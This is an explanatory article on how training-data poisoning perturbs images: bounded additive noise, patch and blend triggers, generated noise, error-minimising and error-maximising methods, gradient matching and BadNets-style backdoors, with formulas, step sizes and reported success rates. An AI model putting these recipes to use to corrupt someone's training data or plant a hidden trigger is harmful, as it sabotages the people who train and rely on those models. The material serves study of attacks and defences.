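# Additive noise, patches and generated noise: the forms of perturbation used in data poisoning

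## What is a poisoning perturbation, and what forms can it take?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A poisoner may change labels, inputs or both. A poisoning perturbation is a change to an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, made before the model learns from it. The change may be faint noise across the whole picture, a small pattern in one corner, or noise that a neural network computes for each picture separately. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) observe that most of the research concerns image classifiers.

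An image classifier is a function f with a large number of adjustable parameters θ. It takes an image x and outputs a class. Training starts from images xᵢ with labels yᵢ and searches for the parameters that make the total loss small:

θ* = argmin over θ of Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The loss L grows as the output moves away from the label. The training images enter this sum directly, so anyone who can change them can shift θ* without editing the model or the code.

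The victim is whoever trains on the altered data, and the victim model is the model they train. A poisoner can rarely experiment on that model, since it does not exist until training is over. Instead, the poisoner usually computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, which they train or already have, and hopes it will also work on the victim model. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, this kind of transfer is the most popular method for degrading a model when the attacker has only partial knowledge of it.

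A poisoner need not be a criminal. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) give the example of a "defender" who adds invisible noise to a selfie before posting it, so that a company that scrapes the picture for a face-recognition system gains nothing from it.

### Three goals

Cinà and colleagues use a street-sign classifier as their running example. In an availability attack, the poisoner tries to make the classifier misread signs in general. In targeted poisoning, the classifier labels one particular stop sign as a speed limit but still reads the other signs correctly. In a backdoor attack, it labels any stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit. The sticker is the trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the poisoner's chosen output. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built such a backdoor with a yellow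 Post-it note as the trigger, and accuracy on clean signs fell by less than 1%.

Targeted and backdoor attacks have to leave the model accurate, because victims normally check accuracy. An availability attack deliberately lowers it. Cinà and colleagues therefore rule out this attack where a customer pays an outside firm to train the model, because the customer would test the model and reject it. The attack makes more sense for data that strangers will collect, like the selfie.

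Targeted poisoning is perhaps the least intuitive of these, since the poisoner alters neither the test image nor any label. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, took a pretrained image network and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They picked a test image z, say of a fish, and an ordinary picture b of a dog. Then they computed a poison p that looks like the dog but whose internal features φ, the activations just before the last layer, lie close to those of the fish:

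p = argmin over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The poison enters the training set with the label "dog", which is what a human would call it. Retraining moves the boundary between the classes until the poison falls on the dog side, and the fish, which is close to the poison in feature space, tends to end up there too. A single poison was enough in all 1,099 trials, while overall test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%. The setting favoured the attack because there were more trainable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801). When the researchers retrained every layer of a different network, they needed about 50 poisons and reached success rates of up to 60%. Two years later, *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) reported targeted misclassification in networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet photograph collection, with only a small fraction of the collection changed.

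### Clean labels and the poisoning rate

Both of these targeted attacks are clean-label, meaning the poisoner changes the inputs but leaves the labels correct. This restriction matters when someone else assigns the labels or when a reviewer looks through the data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) expresses the restriction with two limits, one on how far the features may move (ε) and one on how far the labels may move (ν). Setting ν = 0 gives clean-label poisoning, and setting ε = 0 gives label flipping, which leaves the inputs unchanged. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most backdoor attacks change both inputs and labels. Clean-label backdoors also exist, though NIST notes that they typically need more poisoned examples.

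The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the poisoner modifies, and it varies widely with the goal. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted a backdoor in a face-recognition model with around 50 poisoned images among some 600,000, a rate below 0.01%. The share under a single label can be much higher. The data covered 1,283 people, with fewer than 470 images per person on average, so 50 poisoned images all labeled as one person would make up roughly a tenth of the images with that label.

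Availability attacks are at the other extreme. Huang and colleagues tested error-minimising noise, which lowers a surrogate model's loss on each image, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network trained on clean images scored 94.95% on the test set, while one trained with the noise on every image scored 19.93%. When only 80% of the images had the noise, the clean 20% was enough to bring the score back to 86.85%. Training on that 20% alone gave 84.30%.

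A poisoner can also trade poisoning rate against trigger strength. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) describes what a backdoor requires by the fraction π of examples poisoned within one class and the strength of the trigger. Its budget curve gives the smallest strength that reaches a chosen attack success rate at each π. If that strength grows in proportion to π^(−γ) as π shrinks, the exponent γ measures how quickly the trigger must become stronger, and so more visible, as poisoned examples become rarer.

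### Measuring the size of a change

Write x' for the altered input and δ = x' − x for the difference. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has three values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, and δ has as many entries. It is convenient to scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. Researchers mostly use one of these measures of δ:

- L0 is the number of entries that are not zero. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the name has stuck.)
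- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- L-infinity is the largest absolute value of any entry.

A budget ε is an upper limit on one of them. Huang and colleagues allow 8/255 in L-infinity, or eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, because earlier work on adversarial noise found changes of this size invisible to people. A poisoner can also replace the hard limit with a penalty, such as the β term in the dog-and-fish attack. Shafahi and colleagues obtained the same 100% success in that attack with a hard L-infinity limit of 2/255 instead.

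### The forms in one notation

Additive noise has the form

x' = clip(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where clip cuts any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. The noise can be sample-wise, with a separate δ for each image, or class-wise, with one δ for all images of a class.

A patch or a blend has the form

x' = (1 − αm) ⊙ x + αm ⊙ t

Here t is the pattern, m is a mask of 0s and 1s that marks where the pattern goes, α is the pattern's opacity between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Chen and colleagues used an equivalent formula and got their different attacks as special cases. With m equal to 1 everywhere, a cartoon picture shows faintly through the whole photograph. With α = 1 and a mask in the shape of sunglasses, the face appears to wear sunglasses. They also used different opacities in training and at test. Fifty-seven training images with hard-to-see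 sunglasses at α = 0.2 were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time with fully opaque sunglasses at test.

Generated noise has the form

x' = clip(x + ε·tanh(g(x, c)))

where g is a perturbation generator, a network that takes the image and possibly a condition c, such as a label, a text or a random code. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, used this device in DeepConfuse, an availability attack whose generator sees the image only. The condition is optional elsewhere too: the generator that van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators*, trained computes error-minimising noise in one pass and needs no label.

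### What a poisoner may change, and how the poisoner finds the change

Of these three formulas, the norm bound and the mask determine which changes the poisoner may make, while the generator is a way of computing a change and leaves open which changes are allowed. In the generator formula above, the factor ε·tanh imposes the limit. No pixel value can change by more than ε, and clipping can only make the change smaller, so everything the generator produces is also additive noise within an L-infinity budget of ε.

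Methods that permit the same changes can therefore compute them in quite different ways. Huang and colleagues adjust the noise in small steps along the gradient of a surrogate's loss and push it back inside the budget after each step. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) starts from random values in the first two rows and columns, fills in the rest with a 3×3 sliding window, and scales the result to an L2 budget. Backdoor designers also combine generated noise with a size limit. The trigger in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) is a learned function of the image, η(x), whose L-infinity size must stay below ε for every x. This trigger could reasonably be classed as either generated noise or bounded additive noise.

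With the same ε, a poisoner choosing noise image by image could in principle produce any noise that a generator of this kind can produce for a training set, so the generator offers no wider choice of perturbations. If generated noise does more damage than sample-wise noise in an experiment, the cause must be either a better search of the allowed perturbations or better transfer to a victim model that the poisoner did not know.

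Patches do differ in what they permit, and it helps to rewrite the blend formula as a difference:

δ = αm ⊙ (t − x)

The mask limits the L0 size, since δ is zero wherever m is zero. The opacity limits the L-infinity size to α, since t and x both lie between 0 and 1. A blend at α = 0.2 can therefore change a pixel value by up to 51/255, over six times the budget of 8/255. At an opacity of 8/255 or less, a blend of any picture would count as additive noise within that budget.

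### The numbers for one small image

The L2 size of any δ is at most its L-infinity size times the square root of the number of entries that change. Noise with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 may alter all 3,072 values, so its L2 size can reach √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, but only if every value changes by the full 8/255. Noise drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255 has an L2 size of about 1.0.

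A 3×3 patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels, under 1% of the image, and changes 27 values. Each value can change by up to 1, so the patch's L2 size can reach √27, or about 5.2. Real patches are usually smaller in L2 because the pixels they cover are rarely at the opposite end of the scale. A white patch on mid-grey has an L2 size of 2.6. Whether the patch or the noise is smaller depends on the norm. Even then, the patch is larger than the noise in L2 and far larger in L-infinity, but it is more than a hundred times smaller in L0.

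The forms differ at least as much in how many numbers the poisoner has to choose. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of this size.

| Perturbation | Numbers to choose | What the count depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise noise | 153.6 million | Images × values per image |
| Class-wise noise | 30,720 | Classes × values per image |
| 3×3 patch | 27 | Size of the patch |
| Generator | about 346,000 in one early design | Architecture of the network |

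The patch also needs a position and an opacity, but these hardly change the comparison. The generator figure is an estimate for the smaller of the two networks that Feng and colleagues describe, which has an encoder and a decoder, each with four layers of 4×4 filters and 16 to 128 channels. The estimate assumes colour images and a decoder that mirrors the encoder. Feng and colleagues used a larger network for CIFAR-10 itself. The generator computes all 153.6 million noise values for the 50,000 images from the same weights and, more importantly, would need no more weights for five million images. A poisoner can also run the generator on a picture that did not exist when training ended, but has to compute sample-wise noise afresh for each new picture.

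### Warps, filters and the kinds of trigger

Some perturbations fit none of the three formulas neatly. A warp bends the image slightly, and the backdoor attack WaNet uses one as its trigger. A filter changes the colours or the look of the whole picture. One can still compute δ = x' − x for these changes, but its size is a poor guide to what a person sees. Suppose a warp shifts a vertical edge between black and white by one pixel over the full height of a 32×32 image. Few people would notice, yet 96 values have changed by the maximum amount, and the L2 size is 9.8, more than five times what the noise budget allows. To cover such cases, Cinà and colleagues replace addition with a general manipulation function h, which takes the image and the parameters of the change.

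The same survey sorts backdoor triggers into three kinds. A patch trigger replaces a small block of adjacent input values with a fixed pattern. A functional trigger spreads over the whole image or varies with the input; examples are blended pictures, faint sinusoidal stripes, fake reflections and warps. A semantical trigger (most writers say "semantic") changes something meaningful while keeping the image plausible, for example by adding sunglasses to a face, or using a filter to add a smile or make the person look older.

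The scheme is useful, and NIST has adopted the idea of a functional trigger. But the kinds overlap because they rest on different criteria: where the change sits, how it enters the image, and what it means to a viewer. The survey classes the sunglasses of Chen and colleagues as semantical, although they follow the formula for an opaque patch, and it lists the same paper under functional triggers for its blended cartoons. Cinà and colleagues also distinguish all three kinds from perturbations that a poisoner finds by optimisation. A ready-made trigger takes almost no computation, but it may work less well and be easier to spot than an optimised one.

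### Poisoning and random noise

Training data contain unintended errors from sources such as faulty sensors and tired annotators. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes poisoning from noise in two ways. A poisoner chooses which examples to alter, up to a limit fixed in advance, whereas noise has no such limit and chance determines which examples can be corrupted. By this definition, even a malicious adversary's changes can count as noise if the adversary decides what to do with each example but chance determines which examples are available.

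The definition allows a poisoner to use random values, and these can be effective in practice. When Huang and colleagues drew random noise within the 8/255 budget separately for each CIFAR-10 image, the network still learned. When they drew it once per class and added the same noise to every image of that class, accuracy on clean test images collapsed after about 15 passes through the data. The pixel values were random in both experiments, but in the second, an image's label determined which noise it received.

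## How is small additive noise chosen so that training on it fails?

The poisoner has to fix the noise before the victim model exists, and the victim will then fit whatever images arrive as well as possible. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write this as a problem on two levels:

max over δ of E[L(f(x; θ(δ)), y)], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every image

θ(δ) = argmin over θ of Σ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

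The second line is the victim's training run, which produces the weights θ(δ) that best fit the perturbed images. The first line is the poisoner's search for the noise whose resulting weights do worst on clean images. E is the average over clean images from the same source as the training set.

Researchers can solve the inner problem exactly for some simple models, but for neural networks this takes too much computation. To improve the noise by one gradient step, the poisoner needs to know how a small change in each pixel would alter the final weights, which means differentiating through the whole training run. With batches of 128 images, 100 passes through CIFAR-10 take about 39,000 weight updates. The poisoner would have to carry out all of these updates and work backwards through them for each gradient step. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues tried following only a few of the updates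 but, according to Fowl and colleagues, noted that this did not work on deep networks.

Practical methods put something cheaper in place of the training run:

| Method | Stand-in for the victim's training | Noise the poisoner looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | A surrogate that trains in alternation with the noise | Lowers the surrogate's loss |
| Error-maximising | A finished network with fixed weights | Raises that network's loss |
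| Autoregressive | None | Follows a simple random rule for each class |
| Feature collision | A fixed feature extractor | Moves an image's features onto the target's |
| Gradient matching | The gradient of a surrogate | Imitates training on a mislabeled target |
| Neural tangent | A formula for very wide networks | Raises the predicted loss on clean images |
| Bayes-error | An estimate of the best possible classifier | Raises that classifier's error |

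### Lowering the loss

Error-minimising noise makes the training images easier to fit, which seems an odd way to sabotage training. Huang and colleagues reasoned that if the noise alone brings the loss close to zero, the network has little reason to learn the content of the picture. They replace the two-level problem with one in which both levels minimise the same loss:

min over θ of Σ min over δᵢ of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

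Their algorithm alternates between the two. The surrogate is a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers.

1. Train the surrogate for ten steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed and update the noise on every image 20 times, using x' ← Π(x' − α·sign(∇ₓL(f(x'; θ), y))). The sign keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel value, α is a step of 0.8/255, and Π cuts the noise back to the budget of 8/255.
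3. Repeat until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images.

Twenty steps of 0.8/255 are just enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. The method deliberately trains the surrogate for only a few steps per round. If the surrogate trained for longer, it would presumably fit the pictures by their content, leaving little loss for the noise to remove.

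For class-wise noise, the algorithm keeps one δ per class and updates it by one step for each image in that class. A fifth of the training set was enough to generate the noise. Huang and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10% of the computation of an ordinary training run, compared with 60% for sample-wise noise.

Class-wise noise also did slightly more damage on CIFAR-10, where it reduced clean test accuracy to 16.4%, compared with 19.9% for sample-wise noise. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Accuracy there was 4.0% with class-wise noise and 14.8% with sample-wise noise. The noise from the ResNet-18 surrogate also worked on other architectures, though VGG-11 still reached 29.0% on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise noise.

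These experiments perturbed every training image, which few people could do in practice. Someone who wants to keep their face out of a recognition system controls only their own photographs. Huang and colleagues tested this case on a dataset of 10,575 people by adding noise to the pictures of 50 of them, and computed the noise using a separate set of 100 celebrities. The trained model recognised the protected people in 16% of their clean test photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. The noise was less effective when the same kind of network was used to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The network still did this well for the protected people, because it had learned to compare faces in general from the other 10,525.

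### Raising the loss

Fowl and colleagues took the opposite route and dropped the alternation. They trained a network on clean images, fixed its weights at θ*, and looked for noise that makes this network wrong:

max over δ of Σ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), yᵢ)

An attacker who wants to fool a trained model at test time solves the same problem, and the result is called an adversarial example. Here the poisoner puts the adversarial examples into the training set with their original, correct labels. Each image took 250 gradient steps, with random image transformations applied along the way. Since the weights θ* never change, the poisoner can perturb each image separately, which suits a website that receives photographs one at a time. But someone must first train a good network on clean data.

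On CIFAR-10, a new ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 6.25% on the clean test set, where random guessing would give 10%. Four other architectures scored between 6.1% and 11.0%. When the noise budget was halved to 4/255, the ResNet-18 scored 40.1%.

In the class-targeted variant, the poisoner first decides which class each class should resemble. All dogs might become cats and all cats might become frogs, as long as no class stays where it is. With g(y) for the assigned class, the problem becomes

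min over δ of Σ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), g(yᵢ))

Targeting the noise by class made little difference on CIFAR-10 at the full budget (7.25%), but a large difference on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. On ImageNet, ordinary noise reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 36.6%, and class-targeted noise reduced it to 1.5%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that ordinary error-maximising noise pushes most images towards a small number of classes. If images with many different labels all acquire the same false features, those features are poor predictors of the label, and the victim model can ignore them. Class-targeted noise avoids this because its fixed assignment gives every label its own false features.

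Huang and colleagues had tested sample-wise error-maximising noise a few months earlier and concluded that it does not stop a network from learning. Both teams used a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. Huang and colleagues took 20 gradient steps, compared with 250 for Fowl and colleagues, and do not mention transformations during the optimisation. Either difference could matter, but Fowl and colleagues also report that many other attack settings and crafting networks gave effective poisons, so the number of steps may not be the whole explanation.

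### Why both directions do damage

A model can fit training data perturbed with error-maximising noise and still fail on clean images. Fowl and colleagues found that the victim model correctly classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images but only 6.2% of their clean originals, so it had learned the wrong thing from the data. This does not match the intuition that *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives for raising the loss, which is that a model that cannot fit its training data has not learned much from it.

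Suppose a faint texture has a strength of +0.02 in cat pictures and −0.02 in dog pictures. The budget of 8/255 is about 0.03, so error-maximising noise can move the cats to −0.01 and the dogs to +0.01. The labels don't change, so the victim model learns that a positive value means "dog". It therefore classifies a clean cat, at +0.02, as a dog. With half the budget, the cats would only drop to about +0.004 and a positive value would still indicate a cat, which fits the much weaker results at 4/255.

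When Fowl and colleagues perturbed images of dogs towards cats, the model trained on them labeled clean cats as dogs, and the same held for the other pairs of classes. A model can therefore score below chance, because it uses real features of the test image but attaches the wrong label to them. Fowl and colleagues then gave each perturbed image the label that the crafting network predicted for it, so a dog with cat features was labeled "cat". Training on the relabeled images raised accuracy on clean images from 6.25% to 75.7%.

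The relabeling result shows that noise that lowers the loss, as error-minimising noise does, need not be harmful. The noise that gives a dog cat features lowers a clean-trained network's loss on the label "cat", yet training on such images with that label worked fairly well. In the texture example, noise that lowers the loss would move cats from +0.02 to +0.05 and make a true feature clearer.

The difference probably comes from how the surrogate is trained. Huang and colleagues train theirs on images that already contain noise, so each round can strengthen whatever pattern the surrogate has begun to use, whether or not that pattern occurs in real cats. The pattern becomes a shortcut, a feature that predicts the training labels easily but fails on clean test images because they lack it. On this account, error-minimising noise teaches the victim model a rule that doesn't apply to clean images,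 while error-maximising noise teaches it a rule that does apply but gives the wrong label. This is consistent with the scores, which are about 20% for error-minimising noise and below chance for error-maximising noise.

### Random noise and the class average

The size of the noise alone does not explain the damage. Fowl and colleagues measured 90.5% accuracy with sample-wise random noise, whereas class-wise random noise lowers accuracy to about 10%.

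The class-wise result depends on the network and the size of the noise. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* tested class-wise random noise with an L2 size of 1, roughly the size of uniform random noise within the 8/255 budget. A ResNet-18's accuracy dropped to 18.5%, but EfficientNet, another convolutional network, reached 86.9%. At half that size, the noise had no effect even on the ResNet-18. Huang and colleagues note that victims can also avoid most of the harm by stopping training before accuracy collapses. They found no such stopping point with error-minimising noise.

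All class-wise noise has another weakness, whichever way the poisoner chose it. Take the average of the n images in a class:

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ + δ) = (1/n) Σ xᵢ + δ

Averaging the images in a class blurs the pictures together but leaves class-wise noise δ unchanged, except at pixels that hit the limits of the scale. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If a pixel value varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.25, its average has a standard deviation of only 0.25/√5000, or about 0.9/255, which is small beside noise of up to 8/255. The averaged image is therefore δ plus a smooth blur of colour, and a few clean photographs of the same class would help to estimate that blur. The victim can then subtract δ from every image. Averaging does not work on sample-wise noise, because it yields only the mean of thousands of different perturbations.

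### Noise from a simple rule

Autoregressive noise combines features of both kinds. Every image gets different noise, but all the noise in a class follows the same rule. The poisoner doesn't need a surrogate model, gradients or access to the rest of the data set.

In an autoregressive process, each new value is a weighted sum of earlier ones. With two weights, both 0.5, and the starting values 1 and −1, the sequence goes on like this:

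- 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0
- 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5
- 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.25

The filter (0.5, 0.5, −1) slides along the sequence 1, −1, 0, −0.5, −0.25, multiplying three neighbours at a time by its three values and adding the products. The first position gives 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0, the second gives −0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 0, and the third gives 0 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0. The result must be zero because the filter computes the next value by the rule and then subtracts the actual next value. A sequence that follows the same rule from other starting values also gives zero everywhere. The filter for a different rule, "repeat the last value", is (0, 1, −1), and it gives −1, 0.5 and −0.25 on the original sequence.

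For images, the rule uses eight pixels in the 3×3 sliding window described above to determine the ninth, so it has eight weights. Each class has one rule for each of the three colour channels. The poisoner draws the weights at random and scales them to add up to 1. The poisoner rejects a rule if the values it produces grow without limit, or if the filter of an earlier rule responds too weakly to its noise. Finding suitable rules for ten classes took about 11 hours on one processor. To make the noise for one image, the poisoner fills a 36×36 grid, cuts off the first four rows and columns, and scales the remaining 32×32 pattern to an L2 norm of exactly 1.

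Convolutional networks consist largely of small sliding filters, so this noise should be very easy for them to learn. To demonstrate this, the researchers set the weights of a three-layer network by hand. The first layer has one filter for each of ten rules, the second takes each filter's largest response over the whole image, and the third picks the filter whose largest response is zero. The untrained network classified 5,000 noise patterns per rule with no errors. Scaling a pattern doesn't change the result, because the matching filter's response stays zero. Flat regions of a photograph also give zero, because the weights in each rule add up to 1.

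The experiment on victims used CIFAR-10 and gave every kind of noise the same L2 size of 1. The figures are clean test accuracies in percent:

| Victim model | Autoregressive | Error-maximising | Error-minimising | Class-wise random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.8 | 16.8 | 26.9 | 18.5 |
| VGG-19 | 12.4 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 82.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 9.2 | 15.3 | 32.2 | 12.5 |
| MobileNet | 15.2 | 15.4 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
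| EfficientNet | 13.5 | 16.2 | 23.9 | 86.9 |
| DenseNet | 14.9 | 18.0 | 28.2 | 10.0 |
| Vision transformer | 19.7 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 74.5 |

The last row is surprising because a vision transformer cuts the image into squares and relates them to one another, and does not rely mainly on sliding filters. Autoregressive noise also remained more effective at half the size, where the ResNet-18 scored 14.3%, compared with 25.0% for error-maximising and 48.1% for error-minimising noise. The same ten sets of rules worked on two other ten-class collections, reducing accuracy to 6.8% on house numbers and 11.7% on larger photographs.

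Using an L2 limit somewhat favoured the new method, because autoregressive patterns contain occasional high peaks that would exceed an L-infinity limit. Cutting off the peaks would break the autoregressive rule, so the researchers shrank the whole pattern until its highest peak fitted within 8/255. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 20.5%, about the same as Huang and colleagues had reported for error-minimising noise under that limit.

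### Aiming at one image

Targeted poisoning uses the same bounded additive noise with a different outer problem. The poisoner picks a test image z and a false label t, then chooses the noise δ to make the loss L(f(z; θ(δ)), t) small after the victim trains.

The dog-and-fish attack of Shafahi and colleagues is an example of feature collision. Instead of modelling training, it assumes that the feature extractor φ stays fixed. The target fish ends up on the dog side of the decision boundary along with the poison because the fish is not in the training set, so its correct label has no effect on training.

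Whether the noise works depends on the feature extractor φ, because a perturbation that brings two images together in one network's features may leave them far apart in another's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) therefore computes the poisons on several feature extractors at once. Their feature vectors differ in length and scale, so the method normalises each distance to prevent one network from dominating the sum. An attack can also combine several poisons. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a group of perturbed frog images that surround a target airplane image in feature space. When the decision boundary shifts to include the frogs, it also includes the airplane.

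Gradient matching, the method of Geiping, does without a fixed feature extractor and works on victims that start from random weights. If the poisoner could put z into the training set with the label t, each training step would move the weights against the gradient

g_z = ∇θ L(f(z; θ), t)

That would require a wrong label on the very image in question. Instead, the poisoner perturbs correctly labeled images until their average gradient g_p points in the same direction, which means minimising

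1 − (g_z · g_p) / (‖g_z‖ ‖g_p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. When the victim takes a training step of size η on the poisons, the weights change by −η·g_p, and the loss on z with the false label changes by approximately −η·(g_z · g_p). If the gradients point the same way, this loss falls, and the model moves closer to misclassifying z even though it has not trained on z. The approximation holds for small steps near the weights at which the poisoner computed the gradients. A real training run passes through many other weights, so the evidence that the attack works there is experimental.

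Gradient matching can also be used for an availability attack if g_z comes from a general loss on clean images instead of one target. In the comparison by Fowl and colleagues, this version left a CIFAR-10 model with 53.7% accuracy, while error-maximising noise left it with far less. Gradient matching seems better suited to changing one prediction than to lowering accuracy overall.

### Replacing training with a formula

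Another way around the inner problem is to study a network for which the outcome of training has a formula. Yuan and Wu did this in 2021 with neural tangent generalization attacks, which Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, review. The attack uses the neural tangent kernel

K(x, x') = E over random θ of ∇θf(x; θ) · ∇θf(x'; θ)

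which measures how strongly a training step on x' changes the output for x. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, this quantity stays constant during training, and the average prediction at any time t follows from it directly. With squared loss, a single training example x with label y, and learning rate η, the prediction for a clean image v is

f(v) = (K(v, x) / K(x, x)) · (1 − exp(−η t K(x, x))) · y

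The fraction measures how much of what the model learns from x carries over to v, and the second factor grows from 0 to 1 as training goes on. Because the formula contains no training loop, the poisoner can differentiate the loss on v with respect to the pixels of x and use gradient ascent to increase it. With many examples, matrices replace the numbers.

The formula describes very wide networks in general, and Hapuarachchi and Xiong credit it for the noise's transfer to unfamiliar architectures. But in an experiment they cite, the noise took 5.2 hours to compute, compared with half an hour for error-maximising noise. The kernel matrix is a likelier cause of the delay than the surrogate, which they blame, because error-maximising noise needs a surrogate too. For all of CIFAR-10, the matrix would have 50,000 × 50,000 entries, or 2.5 billion.

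### Making the classes overlap

Zhang and colleagues give up on modelling the victim at all. Their noise aims to raise the Bayes error, the error rate of the best classifier that could exist for a given source of data:

E[1 − max over c of p(c | x)]

If 90% of the images identical to x are dogs, the best guess for x is "dog", which is wrong 10% of the time. The true probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them from the labels of nearby training images, giving closer images more weight. It then moves all the images, each within its budget, in the direction that raises the estimated error. In a two-dimensional toy example, most points drifted towards the other class, and the estimated error rose by 28% to 0.183.

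The method's main advantage is that it still lowers accuracy when half of the training data are clean. On CIFAR-10, training on the half-clean data gave 69.7% accuracy, whereas training on the clean half alone gave 91.2%.

The word "provably" in the title needs some care. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error of the perturbed data does not fall. They also prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of images n grows, with an error of at most

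C₂σ² + C₁ / (√n · σ^(d/2))

before a factor for the number of classes. Here σ sets how far away an image can be and still count as near, d is the number of values per image, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072. Even with σ = 0.9, the factor σ^(d/2) is around 10⁻⁷⁰, so unless C₁ is equally tiny, no real data set is large enough for the bound to mean anything.

Another gap is that the Bayes error limits how accurately any model can classify the perturbed images, while victims care about accuracy on clean ones. The two can differ widely. A network trained on images with error-minimising noise classifies those images almost perfectly and still fails on clean ones. The measured accuracy on clean images is therefore stronger evidence for the method than the proof is.

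### Victims who start from a pretrained network

Most of the results so far come from networks that started with random weights, but in practice many people adapt a network already trained on a large dataset to their own data. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested the older kinds of noise on such networks. They took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, froze its first layers and trained the rest on perturbed CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy rose from 18.5% to 65.2% with error-minimising noise, and from 13.9% to 64.1% with autoregressive noise.

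The frozen layers seem to filter out the noise. Most of a photograph's energy is in broad shapes and gradual changes of brightness, and the early layers of a pretrained network respond mainly to these, while the noise is relatively strong in fine detail. After the first two stages of the pretrained network, the features of a clean image and its perturbed copy were still almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.98. In a network trained from scratch on the noise, the two sets of features became less similar with every stage.

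Hapuarachchi and Xiong ran a similar test on a pretrained ResNet-50, without the usual random crops and flips during training. Error-minimising noise worked best, lowering accuracy to 30.8%. Accuracy was 55.3% with neural tangent noise, 58.0% with autoregressive noise and 76.6% with error-maximising noise. The last figure is far above the 6.25% reported in 2021. Pretraining is a plausible reason, but the learning rate and length of training also differed from the original experiments, and the review does not separate these causes.

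One remedy is to compute the noise on the pretrained network itself. Wang and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy to 28% when the victim used exactly the same weights. With other pretrained weights, accuracy was back at 45% or more, and a poisoner rarely knows which network the victim will download.

Their own method keeps the error-minimising loop and the budget of 8/255 but changes how the surrogate trains. It adds a penalty to the surrogate's usual loss when the surrogate's early layers behave differently from those of a frozen pretrained network. The penalty compares the Gram matrices of the perturbed image in the surrogate with those of the clean image in the pretrained network. These matrices record how strongly each pair of feature channels is active together. The noise is then optimised to lower only the usual loss. Because the penalty keeps the surrogate's early layers close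 to the pretrained ones, noise that such layers would filter out does little to lower the loss, so the search favours noise that reaches the deeper layers.

A CIFAR-10 model with ImageNet weights and frozen early layers reached 33.0% accuracy when trained on data with the new noise, about half its accuracy with error-minimising or autoregressive noise. A network trained from scratch on the new noise reached only 12.3%, so freezing the early layers still removes much of the noise's effect.

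## How does a local patch poison a model?

Most patch attacks are backdoors that still follow the basic design of BadNets, which *DeBackdoor* (2025) credits as the first backdoor attack to use a patch. The attacker copies some training images, stamps a pattern on the copies, relabels them as the target class, and adds them to the training set. At test time, the attacker stamps the same pattern on an image they want the model to misclassify.

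Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original pictures. They ran the attack for all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. In every run, the network gave the false label to at least 99.91% of the stamped test digits, and its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A harder version of the attack aimed to make the network label every stamped digit as the next one up, and it failed on 0.56% of them.

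The false labels force the network to learn the pattern. A stamped 7 with the label 8 still looks like a 7, and only the corner pixel distinguishes it from the thousands of correctly labeled sevens. Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that responded specifically to the pattern.

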